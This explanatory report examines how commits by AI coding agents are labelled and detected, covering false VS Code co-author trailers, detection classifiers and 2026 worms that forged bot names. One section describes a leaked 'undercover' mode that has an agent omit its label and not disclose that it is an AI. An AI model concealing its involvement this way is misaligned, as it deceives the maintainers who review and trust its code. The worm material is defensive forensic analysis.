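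Users first saw the trailers in version 1.117, but the release notes for that version, VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.117* (2026), don't mention the change. VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) lists it a week late, under the heading "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default", so It's FOSS is only partly right that Microsoft made the change without a release note. The entry mentions only chat and agent workflows, although the merged value also covered inline completions. VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) omits the reversal, so someone who relied on the release notes alone would conclude that the label was still on by default.

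### Commits with little or no AI in them

Some of the disputed labels were technically correct. In the thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, the user adithyassekhar first complained of getting the co-author line without using Copilot, then traced it to an accepted inline suggestion that fixed a typo in a changelog. Another developer got the line after autocomplete changed one variable name. A third tested the editor and found that it didn't add the line when autocomplete was off or unused.

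Other labels were false. It's FOSS and Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* both report that trailers appeared on the commits of people who had switched off the editor's AI features with `chat.disableAIFeatures`. Vasyura apologised on Hacker News for enabling the feature without enough checking, and explained that some customers expect an editor to label AI-generated code. According to Windows Central, Vasyura also confirmed that testers had caught the bug before the release, and said the bug, not the backlash, was the reason for the reversal. The third developer's test shows that the bug did not affect everyone, but the correction in 313931 is good evidence that it was real.

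Developers had little chance to catch a false label. VS Code added the line after they wrote the message, so it never appeared in the message box. adithyassekhar noticed it only after opening a pull request, when removing it meant rewriting the commit. If Git is set to sign every commit automatically, the signature covers the false line too.

An investigator should therefore give little weight to a Copilot trailer from 22 April or later unless other evidence supports it. This period has no clear end, because Microsoft releases each version gradually, some people postpone updates, and a commit doesn't record the editor version. This caution doesn't apply to commits by Copilot's cloud agent, which have the bot's name in the author field.

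### Why a false label is as harmful as a missing one

Suppose a project has 1,000 commits and an agent helped write 300 of them. Before looking at any labels, an investigator would estimate a 30% chance that a given commit involved the agent. The table shows how three hypothetical labelling patterns would change that estimate.

| Labelling | Agent commits with a label | Other commits with a label | Chance of agent involvement, label present | Chance of agent involvement, label absent |
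|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly complete | 240 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 100% | 8% |
| Mostly missing | 60 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 100% | 26% |
| Many false labels | 240 of 300 | 350 of 700 | 41% | 15% |

When labels are mostly missing, an investigator learns almost nothing from the absence of one, since the chance that the agent was involved only falls from 30% to 26%. The labels that do exist are still reliable. False labels make both the presence and the absence of a label weaker evidence. Only 240 of the 590 labelled commits (41%) involved the agent, and the chance that an unlabelled commit involved it rises from 8% to 15%, because false labels have removed many human commits from the unlabelled group.

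False labels can also get developers into trouble. A developer quoted by Windows Central feared that appearing to use an AI tool the employer had not approved "could cost people their jobs". Kubernetes bans AI co-authors, so a contributor who had not used AI could seem to have broken the rule. A false label can also help someone avoid blame. One commenter in the Hacker News thread joked that a person could do something "sketchy" and use the trailer to blame the AI.

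### How often the label is missing

It is hard to measure how many agent commits have no label, because researchers usually find agent commits by their labels. A rare exception is the project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents translated a long proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the finished library under human supervision, so every commit without a label in the project's history is known to be missing one.

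Of the project's 2,778 commits, 788 (28.4%) were marked as involving an agent, 464 by an account named after an agent and 324 by a trailer. The other 1,990 looked like human work, largely because early sessions ran in terminals on people's own machines and used the Git credentials stored there. This is the shared-login problem again, in a project whose members had no reason to hide the agents and published their development history for others to study. One project can't establish a general rate, but this one shows that even an openly AI-written code base can look mostly human-written.

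OpenAI's coding agent Codex left even fewer markers. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined merged pull requests from five agents in popular open-source projects and found a marker on fewer than 2% of Codex's commits. The rest appeared under the developer's GitHub login, so the study excluded Codex from its commit measurements. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and OpenAI gave Codex a default label only in February 2026. The figure therefore applies to older commits, which investigators will still have to read, and not to current ones.

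For the other four agents, the study reports how much of each merged pull request was marked as an agent's work:

| Agent | Pull requests | Average share of commits marked | Pull requests with every commit marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 1,428 | 81.6% | 51.8% |
| Devin | 1,813 | 80.1% | 56.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 72.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | 130 | 57.1% | 40.0% |

Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give the share of missing labels, because people also add their own commits to an agent's pull request. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count every unmarked commit as human and treat the agents' shares as a lower bound. In pull requests opened by people, an average of 0.9% of commits had a mark, which suggests that false labels were rare before the VS Code episode.

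### Four ways agents mark their work

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) is the largest count of agent traces, covering more than 180 million repositories. It searches for four kinds of trace, which differ in what they can prove.

| Trace | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| A bot account in the commit | OpenHands | The commit names the agent as author |
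| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit", or a Claude co-author trailer | The agent had some part in the commit |
| A suffix on a person's name | "(aider)" after the developer's name | Which developer used the tool, and on which commit |
| A configuration file in the project | `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules` | Someone prepared the project for an agent, but not which commits it made |

Searching for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of a tool's commits. In data up to autumn 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining bot accounts with message text. Searching for the bot account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Only four projects had Aider configuration files, but searching for the tool's suffix on developers' names found 25,215 commits by 355 people. The true totals are unknown because no method can detect a commit that has no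 trace.

Configuration files provide some evidence of agent use when commits lack labels. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had files for Claude, and 63.6% of these projects also had commits marked as Claude's. The others may have used Claude without labels, or may have added the file and never used it. Finding such a file can give an investigator reason to look more closely at a project's history, but it isn't enough to attribute a particular commit.

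Khosravani and Mockus also compared their census of labeled commits with a separate collection of pull requests by agents, and the two hardly overlapped. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in the collection but only 843 labeled commits in the census. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to squash merges, which can drop the label. This is probably not the main reason for Codex, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found almost no labels on the commits inside its pull requests. The explanation fits Cursor better, because about 73% of the commits in an average Cursor pull request had a label, but the census found no Cursor commits at all. However, the census's search patterns may also have missed Cursor's labels.

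The best remedy is to look in several places. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that projects write for agents, combined commit messages, account names and traces in pull requests. The pull requests added 331 commits, increasing the total from messages and account names by 24%. Researchers have also built classifiers that guess the agent from the style of its work, but such a guess is weaker evidence than a label.

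### Current defaults and the "undercover" setting

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now add a co-author line to their commits by default, though users can turn it off. VS Code's own setting is off by default. The meaning of a missing label therefore depends on the tool and the date. It means nothing on a Codex commit from 2025, but on a Claude Code commit it suggests that somebody changed a setting, told the agent to leave the line out, or lost it in a merge.

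Some people remove the labels deliberately. One developer in the Hacker News thread felt exposed by the label, so they gave Claude a standing instruction to stop "watermarking" commits and rewrote the entire history of Claude-assisted commits. Another replied that AI-written projects should be easy to recognise. An investigator who finds stripped labels shouldn't treat them as a sign of an attack, since embarrassment and company policy are more common reasons for removing them.

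Source code for Claude Code that leaked in March 2026 contained an "undercover" mode for Anthropic employees working in public repositories. Its stated purpose is to keep internal information, such as the code names of unreleased models, out of commits and pull requests. But the instructions also require the agent to leave out the co-author line and not mention that it is an AI. Critics objected that open-source maintainers would then review an AI's code believing a person had written it.

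The concern about code names is legitimate, because a label that includes the model's version could reveal an unannounced model. But it doesn't justify removing the whole label, because a trailer with only the name "Claude" would reveal nothing secret. The employee's name is still on the commit, so someone is accountable for it. Without the label, though, the maintainer isn't told that an agent took part, which is information Anthropic's product includes by default when other people use it.

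### What researchers can and can't learn from labels

Labels let outsiders compare agents' work with other work without access to anyone's session logs. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked passwords and keys, used them this way and found that public commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the baseline rate. That makes labelled commits a sensible place for a security team to start scanning.

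The comparison doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks, because the two groups of commits may differ in other ways. People may use the agent more often in new projects that connect to paid services, where there are more keys to leak. Agents' commits can also be larger, which leaves more room for a secret. In a small sample from projects that use OpenHands, Khosravani and Mockus found that the agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for people's commits. Developers may also have pasted in some of the keys by hand, which the trailer wouldn't show because it applies to the whole commit.

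The labels can distort the comparison because Claude Code commits by people who turn the trailer off count towards the baseline. If experienced developers are more likely to turn it off and also handle keys more carefully, the labelled group will look worse than Claude Code's work as a whole. If the unlabelled commits leak as often as the labelled ones, they raise the baseline and make the difference look smaller than it is. GitGuardian's ratio alone doesn't show which of these is happening.

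Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made a stronger comparison of bugs, using merged pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories over the same period. The odds that somebody had to fix the change within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This still doesn't isolate the agent's effect, because developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. Other measures favor agents. For example, Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones.

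The kind of work matters a great deal in such comparisons. Among commits and pull requests with a recognisable task type, Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits, where bug fixes were more common. Looking only at commits would therefore give a different picture of the agent's work. It could also give a different picture of leaked secrets, if new features are more likely than bug fixes to need a new key.

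### The Linux kernel's rule

A co-author trailer means both that a tool took part and that it shares the authorship. The Linux kernel's developers separate the two. In their documentation on AI coding assistants, they ask contributors to disclose the tool in an "Assisted-by" trailer with the agent's name and the model's version. Contributors can also list specialised analysis tools there, but not ordinary ones such as Git or a compiler.

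The kernel already required another trailer, "Signed-off-by", with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The documentation forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can make the certification. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check that it complies with the licence, sign off and take full responsibility for it. If Dana used Claude on a kernel patch, its message might end with these invented lines:

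```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

The kernel's arrangement is better than a co-author line for most of the cases above. Each commit records the agent, the model and the responsible person, so a copy of the repository includes all three, unlike the disclosures that Kubernetes keeps in pull requests. The kernel's wording is also a weaker claim than the VS Code trailer was, although a developer would still have to decide whether accepting one typo fix counts as assistance.

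The rule depends on people following it, because both lines are ordinary text. Git can add the sign-off automatically from the name in its settings, so an agent that commits from Dana's terminal could add hers even if she hadn't read the patch. The maintainers would see the same line either way, so they would still know whom to ask about the patch but would have to take Dana's word that she reviewed it.

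## Identifying unlabelled agent commits from their style

If a contributor leaves out the "Assisted-by" line, the only public evidence is the commit's message, code, size and timing. Several researchers have used this evidence to train classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. These classifiers label each commit with an agent's name or simply as "agent" or "human". The published scores range from 97% to little better than chance, mostly because the researchers asked different questions and tested their classifiers differently.

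### Telling five agents apart

The highest score, an F1 of 97.2%, comes from *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), published in January, which used 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Ghaleb measured 53 features of each pull request, such as the length of its commit messages, the number of bullet points in its description and the density of comments in its code, then dropped 12 that largely repeated others. Ghaleb trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on the remaining 41. To test the classifier, Ghaleb split the pull requests into five parts and tested it on each part after training it on the other four.

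F1 combines precision (P), the share of the classifier's answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of real cases it finds. The formula is 2PR / (P + R), so a low value of either pulls the score down. When the classifier answered "Claude Code", it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests. Its F1 for that agent was therefore 2 × 0.82 × 0.57 / (0.82 + 0.57), or about 0.67.

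Random guessing among the five agents would be right 20% of the time, but always answering "Codex" would be right 64.9% of the time, because Codex supplied that share of the pull requests. Claude Code supplied only 1.4%. The classifier's 97.2% is an average that weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and always answering "Codex" would score about 51% on that measure. If all five agents count equally, the classifier's average falls to about 89%, compared with 16% for always answering "Codex". The classifier works, but the 97.2% mostly reflects its performance on Codex and Copilot.

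The test included no pull requests by people, and the classifier would attribute even a pull request written entirely by a person to one of the five agents. Ghaleb recommends the classifier to maintainers for flagging contributions that are probably AI-generated, but the test doesn't show that it can tell agents' pull requests from people's.

### Why messages identify agents better than code

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, August 2026) re-examines the same pull requests with a stricter method. It first deletes co-author trailers, links to the tools, template text and the tools' names. It then converts the description, commit messages and added code into lists of numbers, and learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together. It attributes a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest.

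The scores below come from a more even sample, with at most 2,500 pull requests per agent. Random guessing would score about 0.21.

| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Code changes alone | 0.589 |
| Commit messages alone | 0.771 |
| Title and description alone | 0.825 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.890 |
| The same text plus the 41 measured features | 0.909 |
| All of this plus the code changes | 0.907 |

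Code does not help the classifier identify an agent once it has the text describing the changes. For human programmers, code style is usually the better clue. The difference is probably because an agent's maker determines much of how the agent describes its work, while the code has to fit the project. Some agents also let users choose among several companies' models, so two agents may produce code with the same model. Copilot's first commit is called "Initial plan" in 97% of its pull requests. The median commit message is 35 characters long for Codex and 231 for Claude Code, excluding Claude Code's trailer. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that Codex used more headings and lists in its descriptions than the other four agents, and that Cursor's descriptions were unusually polite.

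*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.4% accuracy in identifying which of five models had written a C program. This is easier than attributing a commit, because the models had written complete programs from scratch for set tasks, whereas a commit may change three lines in a file that somebody else wrote. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well classifiers could identify whether a person or one of 11 families of models had written code in nine programming languages. The best classifier had an F1 of only 0.33, with each class counting equally, compared with 0.06 for random guessing.

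Wording is also easy to change. An agent's maker can replace a message template in an update, and a developer can add a line to the project's instruction file asking for short, plain messages. Ghaleb acknowledges that this could lower AgenTag's accuracy, but did not test it. Copying another agent's format is no harder, and attackers have already copied agents' names. Deeper patterns of behaviour can also be imitated. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites work showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to reproduce another model's fingerprint.

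### Training labels that came from the missing marks

To train a classifier, researchers need examples whose author they already know. For some agents, they know the author only from a label in the text, which will be missing from the commits the classifier is needed for. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, so researchers can identify them without relying on the text. Claude Code works under the developer's account, and all 458 of its pull requests are in the data because they had its trailer.

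In Ghaleb's AgenTag results, removing the marks from the text lowered the F1 for Claude Code from 0.717 to 0.446 but hardly changed Copilot's, which went from 0.985 to 0.971. The classifier is therefore weakest on an agent that often works under a person's login, where an investigator would most want help.

The January study doesn't describe removing any marks, which may have affected its account of the agents' habits. It described Codex's commit messages as long and multi-line, but in AgenTag's data they are the shortest. One cause is that the January study measured how well each feature separated the agents, which doesn't show whether an agent scored high or low on it. Trailers also add lines. On average, 84% of Devin's commit messages had several lines with the marks included, compared with 28% without them.

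Deleting the marks before the test doesn't reproduce real use, because every Claude Code pull request in the data came from someone who had left the trailer on. People who turn it off may also edit the agent's messages or write their own. Ghaleb also found explicit signs of AI involvement in 334 of the 6,618 pull requests (5.0%) that the data set listed as human, so some apparent false alarms are probably correct detections.

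The agents' pull requests also come from the collection that hardly overlapped with Khosravani and Mockus's census of commits, so an investigator reading commit histories would find a different mix of agents.

### Deciding whether an agent or a person wrote a commit

An investigator usually has to ask whether an agent was involved at all. In *Agent or Human?* (October 2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues tested this on individual commits. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects and compared agent commits with human ones from the same period, June 2025 to August 2026. The agents were Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, and Claude Code made 83% of the agent commits. The researchers left out Codex because they had no reliable way to label its commits.

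Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures and tested every detector on projects it had not seen in training. One group of detectors used 32 measured features, which remained after the researchers removed overlapping ones from an original 39. Another group used the words themselves, giving more weight to unusual ones. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test.

The table reports AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

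| What the detector uses | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 measured features | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| Words in the message and code | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| Words in the code only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |

Even the detector with the highest precision was wrong about two of every three commits it flagged, and it missed half of the agents' commits. Its weighted F1 was 0.919 because people write most commits and the detector labels most of those correctly, so a maintainer who saw only that score could easily overrate the detector.

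The detectors relied heavily on message length. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages. When Horikawa and colleagues compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543 with the feature-based detector and from 0.860 to 0.600 with the word-based one. A developer's long, careful messages are therefore hard for these detectors to distinguish from Claude Code's. People's messages have also grown longer since 2020, which makes the two harder to separate.

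A stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, performed about as well as the trained detectors, with an AUC of 0.802. It classified a smaller sample after being given 16 labelled examples.

### New projects, new agents and later months

AgenTag did only slightly worse on projects it had not been trained on, with its weighted F1 for naming the agent falling from 0.947 to 0.900. The average F1 with every agent counted equally fell from 0.805 to 0.738, so performance dropped more for the rarer agents.

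Changes in agents over time are a more serious problem. Ghaleb also trained AgenTag on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, and the weighted score fell only to 0.933. But all the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the test can't show how well AgenTag would identify the agents of late 2026.

Horikawa and colleagues tracked a detector for longer, training it on commits from June 2025 and then leaving it unchanged. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. During the decline, the share of Copilot messages containing the "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April. The researchers suggest that a change in Copilot's workflow templates may explain the dip. If so, the detector could give an investigator different results for equally AI-written commits depending only on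 the month they were made.

Agents missing from the training data are even harder to identify. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of training, the word-based detector had an AUC of 0.524 on its commits, close to guessing. The feature-based detector scored 0.702, but it flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at a cut-off chosen on other agents. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports a related problem with web-browsing agents. The agents that were easiest to tell apart when the classifier was trained on all of them were not the easiest to recognise as unknown.

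AgenTag can flag a pull request that doesn't resemble the work of any of its known agents, with an average AUC of 0.837. Ghaleb considers this good enough for "triage rather than adjudication", meaning that maintainers can use it to send a pull request to a reviewer but shouldn't use it to decide who wrote it.

### A base-rate example

Low precision can result partly from human commits outnumbering agent ones. Suppose a project has 1,000 commits, 50 of them by an agent, and a detector finds 90% of agent commits while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones. It will flag 45 of the agent's commits and about 48 of the 950 human ones. A flagged commit is then slightly more likely to be a human's than the agent's, even though both error rates sound small.

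The fraction of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the agent's share of all commits. If s is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, that fraction is ds / (ds + f(1 − s)). In the table, the detector stays the same and only the number of agent commits changes.

| Agent commits in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
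|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |

An investigator can't tell how likely a flagged commit is to be an agent's without knowing the base rate of agent commits, which is usually unknown in a project without labels.

The hypothetical detector is also much better than the real ones. In 1,000 commits with the agent share that Horikawa and colleagues observed, agents would have written 59. The study's word-based detector would flag about 88 commits, correctly identifying about 29 of the agents' commits and wrongly flagging about 59 human ones.

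The same detector can be more useful for estimating the agent's overall share of commits. In the example with 50 agent commits, it flags 9.25% of all commits. Anyone who knows its error rates can calculate the correct share, (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, without knowing which 50 commits the agent made. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier in this way to estimate that AI wrote 28% of the most experienced developers' code on GitHub and 41% of newcomers'. Such estimates need stable error rates. If an agent's maker changes a template, the estimate may rise or fall while actual use stays the same.

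### Using style in an investigation

A classifier can help an investigator with a few hours and thousands of unlabelled commits choose what to read first. Of the 1% of commits that the feature-based detector scored highest, 31.6% were by agents, about five times the overall rate. But these were only 5.3% of all agent commits, so finding nothing wrong among them would reveal little about the others.

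Style detection would help less with the 60 writes that Dana and her agent made under one login. If all 60 were commits and the word-based detector did as well as in the study, it would miss about 12 of the agent's 24 commits, probably including four or five of the 9 from the hijacked session. Even a perfect detector couldn't separate those 9 from the agent's other 15, because all three sessions used the same agent. Style also doesn't show who started a session or what text the agent had read. Changes to a cloud setting or a database may have no message to analyse.

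When someone may have stolen an account, checking whether a commit resembles the account's earlier work can be more useful. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a model for this on the history of the Linux kernel and tried it on two real incidents. In 2021, attackers added two forged commits to the source code of the programming language PHP under maintainers' names. The model ranked 26,680 commits by how unusual they were for their supposed authors, and a reviewer working down the list would have read 274 harmless ones before finding both forgeries. In a 2026 campaign called ForceMemo, the reviewer would typically have read one harmless commit in each project before the forged one, and 126 in the worst case.

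This method depends on the account having a consistent history. If Dana and her agent have shared an account for a year, its history contains both styles, and a forged commit may resemble one of them. Ravich and Fire did not remove AI-assisted commits from their data, so the effect is unknown. They did not test attackers who imitate the account's owner, and they point out that commit messages are easier to copy than working code. They recommend using the scores to rank commits for review, not to block them automatically.

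Style identifies agents more reliably when defenders can influence what they write. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that ask an intruding agent for information such as a written record of a change. They identified the right model out of 15 from the responses about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Agents that they told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing. The method could help a defender link several intrusions that use the same software, but it doesn't identify the attacker, because many people use the same model. It also doesn't work on existing commits.

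A classifier's score is poor grounds for accusing a contributor of hiding AI use. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent's signature on any commit. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI had only provided autocompletion. A high score from a detector would add little to what the maintainer had already noticed, because the detector measures size and wording. A session log or the AI provider's records might show whether an agent wrote the code, but a public project usually can't access either.

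## The 2026 worms: attackers who commit under a bot's name

In 2026, attackers put the names of trusted bots on commits that those bots had not made. Three campaigns between June and August used worms, programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next. The worms stole developers' access tokens and used them to plant malware in more repositories, or in packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Git accepts any text in the author field, so the attackers could pick whichever name seemed least likely to attract attention.

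### IronWorm: commits dated before Claude existed

JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) describes how the security company found the first of these worms. An npm account had republished all its packages within a short period, and each new version ran a hidden program during installation. JFrog's researchers decoded the program's text and searched GitHub for an author address and a commit message that appeared together in it. The search returned 14 commits by "claude". The oldest was dated about 13 years in the past, long before Anthropic made Claude.

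IronWorm backdated its commit in each repository to match the latest genuine one, so the change looked older than it was. It could not alter GitHub's history of automated workflow runs, which showed that the commits had arrived within the previous few days from one developer's account. JFrog concluded that the malware had stolen that developer's credentials. The workflow history therefore showed which account to secure, but not who the attacker was.

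JFrog counted 57 backdated commits across nine GitHub organisations. The true number may be higher, because most of the commits disappeared from GitHub soon after the attack. The researchers also could not inspect about 4,500 contributions that the developer's account had made to private projects that month.

IronWorm's code contains the names of three more bots: Dependabot, Renovate and GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running workflows. The malware was built to use these names when it replaced a workflow file, and "claude" when it changed how a project is built. JFrog never saw it replace a workflow, and every victim the researchers identified had commits by "claude", so the other names are evidence only of what the attacker had prepared. Because the malware was built to match the name to the change, a reviewer can't trust a commit just because it's the kind of change the named bot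 would make.

### A maintainer's investigation of Miasma

On the night of 3 June, the second worm, Miasma, reached the repositories of Ionut-Cristian Florescu, who maintains several JavaScript libraries. *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) describes five commits, one in each of five repositories, with timestamps that fall within 49 seconds. The author was "github-actions" and the message was "chore: update dependencies [skip ci]", but the commits only added a program that steals credentials, along with settings that start it when someone opens the project in a coding tool. The "[skip ci]" tag is an instruction to GitHub not to run the usual automated checks, which might have alerted him.

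Florescu first doubted the author field because the commits were unsigned, whereas GitHub signs commits that its own bot makes through GitHub's servers. He concluded that any unsigned commit by "github-actions" is a forgery. That goes too far, because a workflow can also make commits with ordinary Git commands, and GitHub doesn't sign those. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* left open whether a workflow or a stolen token had produced the unsigned commits. The lack of a signature also didn't distinguish the forged commits from Florescu's own, which he didn't normally sign. His project's settings were better evidence, because its only workflow had read-only access to the code and could not have written anything.

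He still didn't know which credential the attacker had used. In his first post, he considered an attack on GitHub's browser-based editor that a researcher had disclosed the day before, a recent breach at GitHub itself, a compromised add-on in his workflow, and an old infection on one of his laptops. He couldn't test any of these ideas because GitHub had suspended his account and he couldn't log in to see its security log.

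GitHub restored the account on 8 June. Its support staff found that the attacker had used a token that GitHub's command-line tool received on 17 January, according to Florescu's *Miasma worm, Part 2* (2026). The requests came from an address in Microsoft's Azure cloud and went through GitHub's API, the interface for other programs. The staff found no Git operations, so Florescu corrected his earlier statement that the attacker had used "a plain git push". The token's origin also ruled out the browser-editor theory, because that attack steals a different token.

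Florescu had wiped and reinstalled both of his laptops in mid-May as a precaution. This gave him new credentials but did not revoke the old ones, so the January token still worked in June. The log didn't show how the attacker got it. Florescu suspects a compromised package from an earlier wave of attacks, but can't connect the theft to a particular installation. The reinstallation did make the log easier to interpret, because any use of the January token after mid-May was almost certainly not his.

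Once he was back in, Florescu found that he had missed a second malicious commit in each of the five repositories. It was on another branch, this time under his own name. These commits had messages such as "Update deps" and dates between November 2023 and 20 May 2026. The table shows how different searches would have performed on the ten commits.

| Search | Forged commits found | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
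| Author "github-actions" | 5 of 10 | Misses the commits in Florescu's name |
| Commits dated June 2026 | 5 of 10 | Misses the backdated commits |
| Unsigned commits | 10 of 10 | Also returns his own everyday commits |
| The malware's file, on every branch | 10 of 10 | Misses malware with a different file name |
| The January token, in GitHub's log | 10 of 10 | Works only while GitHub keeps the log |

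The forged bot name was unusual even within this campaign. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* describes a later scan that found 808 commits introducing the malware, all but three under a real maintainer's name. An investigator who searched only for suspicious bots would have missed nearly all of them.

SafeDep's first search found 123 affected repositories across dozens of accounts. This is a minimum, because GitHub's code search covers only default branches and skips large files. Six days after SafeDep published the list, 86 of the 123 still contained the malware. Some owners had cleaned only the default branch. The maintainers of one project, a set of installation files for a testing platform, removed the malicious settings from that branch on 8 June but left the malware on three other branches.

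The figure of 73 Microsoft repositories is less certain. Florescu, relying on other researchers' reports, writes that the worm hit 73 and that GitHub disabled them all within 105 seconds on 5 June. SafeDep names two Microsoft repositories in its own findings, so the 73 may include some that GitHub disabled as a precaution. In one of the two, the attacker used a real contributor's stolen token, entered that contributor's name as the author and backdated the commit to March 2020. The author field matched the account, although the contributor had nothing to do with the change.

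### What 1,311 malicious commits had in common

*Riding the Sandworm*, by a researcher who writes as deepspecter, is the largest measurement of these forgeries, covering 1,311 commits that added Miasma to existing repositories. To find out when each commit really arrived, deepspecter used GH Archive, an independent collection of GitHub's public events that records when each push happened and which account made it.

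| Feature | Share of the 1,311 commits |
|---|---|
| No valid signature | 93% |
| Author date well before the push | 75% |
| Author different from the account that pushed | 58% |
| "[skip ci]" in the message | 54% |

The value of a missing signature as a clue depends on how many of the project's ordinary commits are also unsigned. If 90% are unsigned, a missing signature is only 0.93 / 0.90 = 1.03 times as common among the malicious commits, and an investigator learns almost nothing from it. If only 5% are unsigned, the ratio is 0.93 / 0.05, or about 19. A check that looked only for a signature would still pass the other 7% of the malicious commits, or about 92.

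The 58% is compatible with SafeDep's finding that nearly every forged commit used a real maintainer's name, because the two measure different things. Deepspecter counts an author as false only when the name differs from the account that pushed. If the malware steals Dana's token and also enters Dana's name, the author matches the account. Comparing the author with the push record would therefore miss about 550 of the 1,311 commits.

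Dates are a better clue. The typical backdated commit was dated 2.8 years too early, and the most extreme one 12.6 years. Miasma copied the exact timestamp of the newest commit on the branch, so two successive commits with identical times are worth checking. If the newest commit was a merged pull request, the malware could copy its message too. A gap between a commit's date and its push can also have a harmless cause, such as someone publishing an old branch or importing a project from another site. Comparing the two dates therefore helps in choosing which commits to read, but it doesn't prove that any of them are malicious.

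### The "Verified" label on the August commits

The third campaign began on 4 August, when an attacker with access to a maintainer's GitHub account put malware into keyv, a storage library that npm users download about 600 million times a month. The worm then spread to other people's packages. Counts of the damage differ widely:

- Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found 11 malicious releases by the original maintainer.
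- According to The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026), SafeDep confirmed 353 malicious versions of 79 packages, while the security company Aikido reported at least 868 packages and 1,381 versions.
- Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) put the number of packages at over 400.

Aguirre, in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, reports 434 packages for the same 1,381 versions. That is exactly half of Aikido's 868, so one of the two counts may contain an error. Wiz's figure is closer to 434.

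In the part of the malware that communicates with GitHub, Aguirre also found an author address for "claude" next to the GitHub function `createCommitOnBranch`. GitHub signs commits made with this function, and Aguirre concluded that the worm's commits appeared under Claude's name with GitHub's "Verified" label.

GitHub's documentation contradicts this. A program that calls the function can't choose the author or committer, and GitHub rules out adding that option later. GitHub lists the credential's owner as the author and signs the commit. Programs that need to set the author have to use a different interface, and GitHub then doesn't automatically sign a bot's commit. By these rules, a commit with an invented author couldn't have GitHub's automatic signature.

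The records from that morning fit the documentation. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) lists five signed commits to keyv within five seconds, all by github-actions[bot]. Snyk looked up one of them through GitHub's API and found the same author. The commits that put malware into the published packages were unsigned. Neither company reports a verified commit with "claude" as its author. Aguirre worked from text inside the program without tracing what it did, and acknowledges that this shows capabilities rather than behaviour. The report is therefore right that some of the worm's commits were verified, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they were in Claude's name.

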